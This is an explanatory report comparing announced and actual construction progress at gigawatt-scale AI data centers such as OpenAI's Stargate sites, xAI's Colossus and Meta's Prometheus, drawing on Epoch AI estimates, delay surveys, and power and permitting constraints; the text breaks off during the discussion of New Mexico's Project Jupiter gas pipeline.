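# Will gigawatt-scale AI data centers such as Stargate be built as fast as announced?

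## What was promised, and how progress is measured

An AI data center is one or more neighboring buildings full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. The largest now under construction will each be able to draw at least a gigawatt (GW) of electric power. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that this is enough for around a million American homes. The best-known project of this size is Stargate, a set of sites across the United States that will serve OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its main partners are the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Oracle, a hyperscaler, or very large cloud company. Competitors have plans on a similar scale. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company would spend hundreds of billions of dollars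 on data centers, including Prometheus and Hyperion (Goldman, Fortune, 2025).

Judging whether Stargate is being built as fast as announced takes more than comparing two dates, because the companies have stated the promise in dollars, in gigawatts and in contracts signed, and because a data center passes several points at which someone can truthfully call it finished.

### The promises in order

Stargate became public at the White House on January 21, 2025. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) said the new company would move "very, very quickly" and offered emergency declarations to help it generate electricity at its own plants. Of the three executives who spoke next, only Masayoshi Son of SoftBank gave a deadline in these opening remarks. He told Trump the partners would start deploying $100 billion immediately,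 with a goal of $500 billion within four years, "within your term", which ends in January 2029. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said ten buildings were already going up in Texas and the number would grow to twenty, but neither he nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a completion date.

Ellison's figure of ten buildings looks too high. *Building OpenAI's Stargate* (2025), a feature in the trade magazine Data Center Dynamics, reports that builders started on two buildings at Abilene, Texas, in June 2024 and on the other six only in March 2025.

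The written version, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), repeated Son's figures less firmly, stating that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years. It gave no figure in gigawatts and no opening date for any site.

Six months later, on July 22, OpenAI gave figures in gigawatts. *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced an agreement to develop 4.5 GW beyond Abilene, again without a completion date. It also restated the January promise as $500 billion for 10 GW over four years, and said OpenAI now expected to exceed that. Neowin's *OpenAI expands partnership with Oracle for 4.5 GW of additional data center* (2025) recounts that the press had already reported the project was behind plan, and that OpenAI disputed this. Also on July 22, Altman posted photographs of Abilene and conceded that it is "easy to throw around numbers".

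On September 23, 2025, OpenAI (2025) named five more sites, which brought the plan to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion over three years. The company said it was ahead of schedule to secure the full 10 GW by the end of 2025. Two of the new sites, both SoftBank projects, had the most specific dates anyone had yet offered. The Lordstown, Ohio, site was "on track to be operational next year", and together with the site in Milam County, Texas, it could scale to 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027. Reuters reported that a Michigan campus took the total past 8 GW and $450 billion at the end of October.

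By April 29, 2026, OpenAI was describing its original commitment as "securing" 10 GW by 2029, and it said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed that mark. Capacity counts as secured once a company signs for it, even if it is not running any chips yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), as corrected, estimates that about 0.3 GW of Stargate was operating that month. So OpenAI had met its target almost three years early if the target was signed capacity, but had built about 3% of it if the target was operating capacity. The second reading is the one worth testing, because Son's audience in January 2025 is unlikely to have thought he meant signed contracts.

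Two chip deals have the same 10 GW figure as Stargate. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the two companies deployed 10 GW of Nvidia systems, the first of them in the second half of 2026. Broadcom promised another 10 GW of custom chips by 2029, according to DCD. These chips need data centers to house them, so adding the deals to the Stargate sites probably counts some capacity twice.

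### Who owns, builds, finances and uses a site

At the launch, Stargate was a company with Son as chairman. SoftBank was responsible for its finances and OpenAI for its operations, and the other initial equity funders were Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. By July 2025, OpenAI was using the name for its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included its partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave.

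The sites themselves are stacks of separate businesses. Abilene has at least five layers:

- Lancium owns the land and provides the power infrastructure, which is where its role ends, as Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, explains.
- Crusoe leases the land from Lancium and constructs the buildings.
- A joint venture of Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure finances them. It raised $11.6 billion in debt and equity for the second phase, Bisnow reported. DCD puts the total at $15 billion, with $9.6 billion of that in two loans from JPMorgan.
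- Oracle has a 15-year lease on the site and owns the chips.
- OpenAI uses them.

The Abilene site also predates Stargate. Crusoe first planned 200 MW there for Oracle, which was in talks to supply Elon Musk's company xAI. When Musk withdrew, OpenAI took xAI's place. The site was therefore already seven months into construction when Stargate started, a head start that none of the later campuses had.

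The arrangement is similar at other sites. Oracle is to own the chips at four more of them, and SoftBank at Milam County and Lordstown. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build and operate the Milam County site. OpenAI and SoftBank have each invested $500 million in SB Energy. Related Digital is developing the Michigan site, with financing from its own equity, Blackstone funds and long-term debt, according to Oracle (2026). *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* (Pitcock, 2025) describes Oracle as the future tenant and operator and OpenAI as its customer. OpenAI makes most of the announcements, but it depends on developers, lenders, power suppliers and chip owners to meet the dates.

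### Seven sites and two kinds of gigawatt

Companies quote either IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware alone needs, or facility power, which adds cooling and other overhead and is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times as high. Both figures are maximums, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

The table gives the planned facility power and completion dates that Epoch projected in April 2026. The IT power figures come from Epoch's later estimates for the individual sites.

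| Site | Developer | Facility power (GW) | IT power (MW) | Projected completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 1.2 | 824 | Q4 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 | 1,400 | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | 2.2 | 1,750 | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 1.2 | 857 | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 | 902 | Q4 2028 |
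| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 | 988 | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | under 0.3 | no estimate | unknown |

Abilene shows how the two units are related. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists eight buildings with 103 MW of IT power each, or 824 MW in total. Multiplying this total by 1.4 gives about 1.15 GW, close to the 1.2 GW that the campus's backers advertise.

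Confusing facility power with IT power can make a site seem to grow or shrink. Verdict reported Port Washington as almost 1 GW of AI compute capacity, while Epoch lists the same four buildings at 1.3 GW. The choice of measure also affects how close the sites come to the promised 10 GW. All seven add up to a little over 9 GW of facility power. The six with IT estimates add up to only 6.7 GW of IT power, which would leave a gap of a third if that is what the target meant. OpenAI did not specify in its 2025 announcements which measure it meant. Its September 2025 tally also included projects with CoreWeave and a possible additional 600 MW near Abilene, which the table leaves out.

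Epoch AI expects five sites to be completed in late 2028, a shared date that it reached through separate inferences rather than from a coordinated schedule. For Milam County, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* starts from earlier projects, which took a median of 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to 1 GW. That pace gives a date of about January 2028, to which Epoch adds a year because delays are more likely than speedups. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* bases its date on the utility's timetable, under which full power arrives in December 2027 with a possible one-year extension. The Wisconsin date, in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*, comes from an environmental filing. All of these dates fall within weeks of Son's deadline, which on paper leaves almost no room for delay, although Epoch's dates for Milam County and Michigan already allow for some.

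Projections for the two SoftBank sites are well behind the announced schedule. OpenAI's 18-month timeline ends in March 2027, about 21 months before Epoch expects the Milam County site to be complete. At Lordstown, Epoch could see cleared land in early 2026 but no large data center under construction.

### When is a data center finished?

Keith Heyde, OpenAI's director of physical infrastructure, told DCD that he thinks of the work in layers, with power and land at the bottom, then the shell, then the IT equipment. A developer first acquires the land, files for building and air-quality permits and arranges an electricity supply. Crews then clear the ground and build the shell by pouring foundations, raising a steel frame and adding a roof. Next they install coolers, backup generators and either a substation for grid power or a plant that generates power on site. The tenant then brings in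 racks of chips, connects them and tests them. Strictly speaking, the building is operational only when the chips are in place and have power. A large campus goes through these steps building by building, so it is partly open and partly under construction for a year or more.

The first building at the Shackelford County site has three different dates, depending on the stage. Vantage said it would deliver the building, meaning hand the structure over to the tenant, in late 2026. The state filing for the building gives February 2027 as the end of construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months to that date for installation and commissioning, and estimates that chips will be working in August 2027. On September 4, 2026, the site had no operating capacity, but Epoch AI could see five roofed shells, with coolers and generators being installed at three of them.

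Companies' dates are hard to compare because, as Epoch AI notes, some count from the day a site first draws power and others from the day a computing cluster comes online. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had "delivered" six of Abilene's eight buildings to the customer. Since Oracle owns the chips there, Epoch takes "delivered" to mean that the chips are ready for use, a much later stage than Vantage's delivery. OpenAI called parts of Abilene "up and running" in July 2025, a month after the first racks arrived, but Epoch dates the first fully operational building to late September. By default, Epoch allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

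### How Epoch estimates capacity, and how far off it can be

Most of the independent figures on these sites come from Epoch, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how its researchers arrive at them. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually has to stand outside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph it. Researchers identify the type of cooler, count the units and the fans on each, and measure them. Epoch has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and from the fans and dimensions this model gives the heat each unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

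IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak overhead ratio

The first formula includes a division because power supplies and lighting, as well as computers, give off heat. For the ratio in the second formula, Epoch uses 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for the site.

A check on the model used a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW of cooling by the industry's standard conversion.

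Epoch checks the images against permits and company disclosures where it can. Air-quality permits list the number and size of backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak load, though plans can change after the filing. When a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch multiplies that number by the server power per chip and by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment. It trusts this method more than counting cooling fans. For Abilene, it had six values for facility power, from 139 to 190 MW per building, and chose 147 MW.

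Epoch estimates that about 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (this factor is unrelated to the overhead ratio). For a site it puts at 1,000 MW, the true value would therefore be between about 710 and 1,400 MW four times out of five. That is precise enough to distinguish a half-equipped campus from a complete one, but not to show whether a site has just crossed a gigawatt. Epoch also adjusted its cooling model to fit its reference cases, so the model's close agreement with them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. The method also depends on identifying equipment correctly. When researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got an impossible 1.5 GW for one building.

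The error range covers capacity but not timing, which is also hard to estimate because a photograph of a finished exterior reveals little about the racks inside. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 600 MW was operating at Abilene, where four buildings looked complete. Five days later, Oracle said the figure was 200 MW. Epoch then halved its estimate to 300 MW of facility power and moved its expected completion date for the whole campus from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth. Even the current figure of 824 MW is partly a projection. Oracle has confirmed 618 MW, and Epoch included the last two buildings based on the pace of the earlier ones.

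In late November 2026, Epoch's database covered 96 data centers with 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW of facility power, which Epoch estimates is a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch adds a planned site only after construction has started, and only if it judges that the project has a significant chance of completion. The database therefore omits campuses that are announced but never begun, so any punctuality rate calculated from it will overstate how punctual announced projects are overall.

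## The case that serious projects are built close to schedule

Those who expect the big campuses to open roughly on time accept that many announced data centers will never be built. Their claim covers only projects that already have land, power, permits and a paying tenant, which they expect to open within a few months of the stated date. Abilene is the natural first test because it is further along than any other Stargate campus.

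### Abilene against its first target

In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) expected to energize the first two buildings in the first half of that year and to complete the other six in mid-2026, bringing the campus to 1.2 GW. The table lists the dates by which Epoch AI considers the buildings operational, along with Epoch AI's evidence.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
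| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 | Completion date in a state filing, satellite images |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 | Estimate, from finished exteriors in March and a statement by Oracle in April |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 | Estimate, from the pace of the earlier buildings |

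On these dates, half the campus was running at the mid-2026 deadline and the rest followed about four months later. The share running at the deadline may have been less than half. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, citing a Crusoe press release, reports that buildings 3 and 4 were still not online in June 2026. Crusoe's building permits had listed March 2026 as their completion date.

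Even the November date may be too early. On November 20, Oracle still described construction at Abilene as close to completion, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026), so some work presumably remained. The delay is therefore at least four months, and quite possibly more than five, on a schedule that had about 15 months left when Crusoe published it.

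Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that Epoch expected the last two buildings in July until its April correction. The official target moved too. By the spring of 2026, Converge Digest's *Crusoe Plans 900 MW Campus in Abilene to Support Microsoft Workloads* gave the end of 2026 as the date for 1.2 GW, which the campus will probably meet. But mid-2026 is the fairer standard, because almost any project looks on time when measured against its most recent target.

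Whether the first phase was on time also depends on what counts as finished. Crusoe (2026) states that it energized the first two buildings in under a year, which would fit its original target. By Epoch's dates, however, the chips in those buildings were not fully working until late September and late December 2025. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter.

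Even so, this is a fairly good result. Crusoe had never built a large data center before, yet Abilene's first two buildings took 12 months from the start of vertical construction to operation, and Cleanview has not measured a faster build. The delay of around five months is also small compared with the several years that some skeptics expect for other sites.

### Scoring a forecast for five sites

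Abilene had a head start on the other Stargate campuses, so it may not be typical. Epoch AI's predictions from November 2025 allow a broader test. Epoch predicted the month in which each of five American sites would pass 1 GW of facility power: Abilene, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Microsoft's Fayetteville site in Georgia, and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio.

Epoch's later records give IT power, which has to be converted to facility power to score the forecast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes by default that facility power is 1.2 times IT power at hyperscaler sites and 1.4 times at other sites. Hyperscaler sites therefore pass 1 GW of facility power at about 833 MW of IT power, and other sites at about 714 MW. New Carlisle, for example, had 626 MW of IT power in December 2025 and 910 MW in March 2026, according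 to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. At the hyperscaler ratio, that is 0.75 GW and 1.09 GW of facility power, so the site passed 1 GW by late March.

The other rows use the same method, with figures from the Abilene record above and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (the current name of the Fayetteville site) and *Meta Prometheus*.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power (MW) | Ratio | Facility power (GW) | Result |
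| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 in March 2026 | 1.2 | 1.09 | Passed, about 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 in June 2026 | 1.4 | 1.32 | Passed, up to 4 months late |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 636 since June 2026 | 1.2 | 0.76 | Not passed |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 on November 30, 2026 (estimate) | 1.2 | 0.81 | Not passed |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 on November 1, 2026 (estimate) | 1.4 | 1.15 | Passed, about 4 months late |

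None of the five sites reached 1 GW by its scheduled month. Three passed it within the next four months, and two, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus, still have not. The choice of ratio matters little except for Abilene, which would fall just short, at 0.99 GW, with a ratio of 1.2. Even at 1.4, Fairwater Atlanta would have 0.89 GW and Prometheus 0.95 GW. The finding that New Carlisle and Colossus 2 passed 1 GW has some outside support. Cleanview's own satellite analysis also shows New Carlisle passing 1 GW in March, and Epoch's June figure for Colossus 2 draws on a filing that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, made for its share offering.

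The two failures have different causes. Fairwater Atlanta turned out smaller than forecast. Epoch had called it a borderline case. It now estimates the finished site's IT power at 636 MW, a level the site reached in June. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch does not know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

Prometheus is a clearer case of delay. At the end of August, Meta had finished the outsides of twelve tent-like buildings in the northern part of the site, but the gas plants to power them were not yet ready. On Epoch's current schedule, the site will reach 868 MW of IT power, or 1.04 GW of facility power, in July 2027, about 14 months after the forecast date. Part of that gap exists because Epoch stopped counting six buildings there in April 2026, after learning that they were not for AI.

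All five forecast errors were optimistic, and the forecasts covered short periods. Epoch expected New Carlisle to pass 1 GW within three months of the forecast, but it took four and a half. Still, a prediction in November 2025 that the United States would have a few gigawatt-scale AI data centers by the end of 2026 would have been right. The sites were also built quickly. Going from the first clearing of land to 1 GW took under 16 months at Colossus 2, about 25 at New Carlisle and 29 at Abilene.

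New Carlisle also shows how loosely people use the word "operational". DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described the campus as fully operational in October 2025, when seven of its 30 planned buildings were running. According to the article, construction began in September 2024 and those seven buildings were working seven months later. Epoch puts the time at about 16 months, counting from the first land clearing in February 2024 and listing the buildings as operating by June 2025.

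### Why the delay surveys disagree

Several groups published much gloomier figures in 2026. Sightline Climate, a data firm, found that as many as half of the world's data center projects due that year could face delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 GW of capacity scheduled for 2026 showed no sign of construction, even though a typical build takes 12 to 18 months.

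SynMax, which analyzes satellite images, estimated for the Financial Times that about 40% of American AI data center projects due in 2026 were at risk of missing their dates, and expected major ones to be more than three months late (summarized in Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, 2026). A white paper from the University of Oxford and the financial firm Marex estimated that 35–50% of planned AI data centers were behind schedule. Stephen Lezak, who co-wrote the paper, calls much of the announced capacity "bragawatts" (Oxford Smith School, *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule*, 2026).

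The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks such counts are badly misleading. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that over the previous six months, the firm's forecast for capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for sites that North American hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that developers build and lease out.

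Most of the disagreement comes from whether people count all the capacity expected in a year or only the capacity under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite Sightline figures showing roughly 12 GW of US capacity expected in 2026, of which about 5 GW was under construction. If none of the other 7 GW opens in 2026 and a tenth of the 5 GW is also late, then 63% of the expected capacity (7.5 of 12 GW) misses the year, but only 10% of the capacity under construction (0.5 of 5 GW) does.

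SemiAnalysis objects that the larger denominator includes projects nobody should have expected in 2026. Data City's developer announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images show no work at the site. Cloudburst, a Texas project, planned only 50 MW of its 1.2 GW for 2026, yet some public estimates counted the full 1.2 GW as due that year. SemiAnalysis also objects that the denominator leaves out many real projects, since by its count the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction.

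Something similar may have happened with Stargate's Shackelford County campus. Tom's Hardware says all 1.4 GW is due in the second half of 2026, but Vantage gave late 2026 as the date for the first building. In early April, SynMax saw six cleared plots there, with visible work on only one, and considered 2027 more realistic even for that first building. OpenAI and Oracle replied that the work was on schedule. Both sides could be right, because Vantage plans to hand over the building months before Epoch expects working chips there.

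SemiAnalysis's own numbers need some care too, because a forecast can stay the same while a project runs late. If a company promises a building for June and SemiAnalysis correctly forecasts December, the forecast never changes but the building is six months late. Year-end totals also don't show delays within the year. In Epoch's estimates, Abilene's last two buildings slipped from July to November, which would not have changed a forecast for December 2026.

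It is also hard to decide which projects are serious. SemiAnalysis considers a project past the riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a defined power supply and approved permits. Stargate's New Mexico campus, the largest of the American sites in the plan, had Oracle as its tenant but neither an approved air permit nor a secure gas supply. In June 2026, Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, although SemiAnalysis had by then moved its estimate for first power to 2029. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Oracle sent the developer the notice in September. Such a notice is a formal claim that events outside a party's control have disrupted a contract.

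SemiAnalysis deserves credit for calling that delay early. But the case also limits what its argument can prove, because it shows that a campus with a famous customer and a hyperscaler's backing can still fail the test. The claim that serious projects are on time is informative only if someone lists those projects beforehand, and SemiAnalysis shares its full list only with paying clients.

Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Sightline, SynMax and SemiAnalysis all sell data or analysis, and the SemiAnalysis article advertises its paid models throughout. Marex, which serves commodity traders and producers, funds the Oxford research program. Epoch sells advisory services, but it publishes its site estimates for free, so outsiders can check them.

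Axios reported that, by Sightline's count, more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. This may be Sightline's most useful figure because it measures what happened, while the figures for 2026 were still predictions. It suggests that delays are common but not the norm. Sightline had also recorded only nine cancellations, and it expected more capacity to come online in 2026 than the record of nearly 6 GW set in 2025.

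### How fast Musk has built

Elon Musk's data centers in Memphis are the best evidence that construction can go much faster than at Abilene. His company xAI built the first of them, Colossus 1, in 122 days, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). The dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* imply 131 days, from the start of work on the site on April 24, 2024, to September 2, by which time 100,000 H100-equivalents were running.

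This is less of a guide to gigawatt campuses than it seems. xAI put its chips into a former Electrolux building, so it did not have to construct a shell, although SemiAnalysis describes the site as built from scratch. The September 2024 version also had only 139 MW of IT power, about as much as one and a third of Abilene's eight buildings.

Colossus 2 is a better comparison, although xAI again started with an existing warehouse. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculated that xAI installed 200 MW of cooling there in six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to install the same amount at Abilene. Cooling can be installed before the chips are running, but Epoch's figures for IT power in operation show a similar gap. Colossus 2 had 239 MW less than eight months after land clearing began, while Abilene took almost 19 months to reach 206 MW.

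Musk's schedules have still slipped. In November 2025, Epoch AI noted that xAI was projecting 12 months from the start of construction to 1 GW for Colossus 2, which meant February 2026. On April 6, the site had 490 MW of IT power, or about 0.69 GW of facility power, and Epoch's first estimate above 1 GW is from June 15. SemiAnalysis had expected Colossus 2 to be the world's first gigawatt data center, but on Epoch's figures New Carlisle reached a gigawatt first. Colossus 2 has since overtaken it, with 1,246 MW of IT power to New Carlisle's 1,037 MW in Epoch's latest ranking.

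SpaceX now plans to build on a far larger scale. On the company's first earnings call, Musk spoke of 10 GW in 2027, and SpaceX has since raised the figure to about 13 GW, according to Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. They think the plan is possible. By early November 2026 they could see 3.6 GW under construction and had identified sites for more than 9 GW. They report that one new building in Memphis took about five months to build, and they expect another nearby to take four.

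This would be more than twice what Sightline counted coming online worldwide in 2025. SpaceX would also have to start and finish over 9 GW in about 14 months, while Colossus 2 took about 20 months to reach its current facility power of about 1.7 GW. That pace is conceivable if individual buildings really do take four or five months. But a delay like the one at Colossus 2 would push much of the total into 2028, and SemiAnalysis has so far located less power for these sites than they would need. The total seems more likely than not to fall well short of 13 GW, although even half of that would be extraordinary.

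### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the boldest forecasts of this growth in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the largest AI training cluster to have about a million H100-equivalents and need about 1 GW in 2026, then 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030.

The first step of Aschenbrenner's forecast was close to exact. Epoch estimates that Abilene had 1.02 million H100-equivalents and about 1.15 GW of facility power on November 1, 2026, and Colossus 2 has more. When Aschenbrenner was writing, no site in Epoch's records had even a quarter of a gigawatt of IT power. But he was forecasting training clusters, and a company can divide a campus among many users and tasks.

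The 2028 forecast looks much too high for a single site. The largest site Epoch projects for that year is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power. At 1.2 times IT power, its facility power would be 2.7 GW, a little over a quarter of the forecast.

Growth rates help explain why he could be right about 2026 and wrong about 2028. Tenfold growth every two years means doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the record-holding site has doubled at that rate since August 2024, but that its power capacity has doubled only every ten months because newer chips do more computing per watt. At the slower rate, 1 GW in 2026 would grow to about 5 GW in 2028 and 28 GW in 2030.

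One can therefore argue that computing capacity is the measure that matters and that it has kept to his pace. That is harder to argue for 2028. Epoch projects that the largest site at the start of that year, Meta's Hyperion, will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, while his trend implies 10 million. However, Epoch lists only sites where construction has begun, and a builder as fast as xAI could break ground in 2027 and still finish in 2028.

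The objections to the 2030 figure of 100 GW are about its size. It is more than the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid, which Knuhtsen and colleagues put at about 85 GW. At about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which Epoch considers typical, it would cost around $3 trillion. Nobody has started a site even a tenth that size. The 10 GW step is more plausible if it counts all of a company's sites together rather than a single campus, and SpaceX's plan would then reach it a year early.

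## The case that power, equipment and permits will hold construction back

The delays at Abilene and the other early campuses have mostly lasted months. People who expect longer ones point out that a data center can be built in about a year, while a gigawatt of electricity can take several years to arrive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that he had enough chips but too few powered buildings to plug them into. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had told investors that summer that power was the biggest constraint. Both remarks are more than a year old. They are also better evidence of how many campuses a company can start than of whether a particular one will open on time, since Amazon's New Carlisle site later reached a gigawatt on grid power.

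### Waiting for the grid

A developer that wants grid power joins an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for a grid operator's permission to connect. The utility then studies whether the new demand would overload its lines or leave too little generation for other customers. To supply a gigawatt, it often has to build substations and high-voltage lines first, which need their own permits and equipment. If one project drops out, the utility may have to redo its studies for the projects behind it. Cleanview reports that between 2022 and 2024 the wait in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests.

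The queues are nevertheless a poor forecast of demand. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests from large customers totaling more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85 GW. Many developers apply before they have financing, equipment or a customer, because a place in the queue is worth far more than it costs. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis consider 311 GW of the Texas requests to be phantom data centers. They report that speculative filings slowed after the state began requiring developers to prove they control the land, pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and agree to cut consumption when the grid is short of power.

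Data centers account for at least 87% of the Texas requests, or about 357 GW. Even without the 311 GW of phantom projects, about 46 GW would remain, more than half of the state's record peak demand. The phantom projects also slow down the real ones, because the utility has to process both and can't always tell them apart.

### Generating power on site

Developers can avoid the queue for grid connections by generating power on site, and OpenAI's partners have done this more aggressively than anyone else. Cleanview counts 6.8 GW of generation that Stargate developers are building for themselves. Permits for these plants can come very quickly. In August 2024, Crusoe applied to build a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene, and Texas approved it six days later.

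Turbines are harder to get. Most gas power stations use combined-cycle turbines, which recover waste heat to generate extra electricity, and lead times for these have grown to as long as seven years. Their three main manufacturers lost money when a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s, and they have chosen to raise prices rather than expand production much. Developers have therefore bought other kinds of gas generator. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines derived from jet engines. Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines, with a combined capacity of 2.58 GW, for its campus in Shackelford County. That is 29% more than the campus's planned facility power of 2 GW, presumably because a site that relies on its own plant needs spares in case engines break down.

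Transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, are a bottleneck both for sites connected to the grid and for those that generate their own power. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that the average wait for a large one was about two and a half years. Developers can plan around a known wait, but late deliveries are harder to plan for. At a New Jersey site that the developer DataOne is building for the cloud company Nebius, Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the plan was to finish the first 50 MW building in four months and reach 100 MW by the end of 2025. Late deliveries added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment caused further delay. In mid-December only about 25 MW was running. The first building took 10 or 11 months, which SemiAnalysis still considers very fast.

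On-site power is also expensive. Cleanview estimates that a typical powered shell, a data center building without its chips, costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that his company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants. The difference of $8–10 billion is several times the cost of a conventional gas plant of that size, so it probably reflects more than the power supply, perhaps including rushed construction. The premium could still be worth paying if it brought tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips into use years earlier.

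It is less clear whether on-site power speeds up construction. Cleanview argues that New Carlisle's lead over Abilene is evidence against it. That comparison is limited, because Abilene's 360 MW on-site plant covers only 30% of the site's planned 1.2 GW. The sites in Shackelford County and New Mexico will be better tests.

Nuclear power will arrive too late to help much in meeting Son's January 2029 deadline. As of 2025, Constellation planned to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in 2027 to supply Microsoft, and NextEra planned to restart Iowa's Duane Arnold plant for Google in early 2029. Each would produce less than a gigawatt. Small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, will take longer. Google's first, from the startup Kairos Power, is due in 2030.

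### Project Jupiter

The Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, also known as Project Jupiter, shows how these problems can combine. The campus is meant to run entirely off the grid, and Cleanview found no public plans to connect it later, so it needs a power plant and a gas supply before it can run chips at scale.

The project's first problem was its air permit. In November 2025 the developers applied to build two gas plants on the site, each as a "minor" source of pollution. A plant that could emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year would count as a major source and face a much more demanding review. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the applicants asked for limits of 248.90 tons at one plant and 249.97 at the other. Counted together as a single source, the plants would have been at almost twice the threshold. State regulators calculated that they could emit up to 521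 and 388 tons respectively, and considered the requested limits too close to the threshold to enforce. The developers had not secured the turbines either, and one application listed two models, "depending on availability for purchase".

In March 2026 the regulators postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developers' plans to amend the applications. On April 27 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed Bloom Energy fuel cells instead, which convert gas to electricity without burning it in an engine and would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The change largely addressed the original objection, but it restarted the permit process and left the campus just as dependent on gas.

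The gas is to come through a new pipeline, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) shows, which would be less than 18 miles long. The pipeline company, Transwestern, had agreed to have it in service by August 15, 2026, and applied in January for a fast-track federal approval. Two things went wrong:

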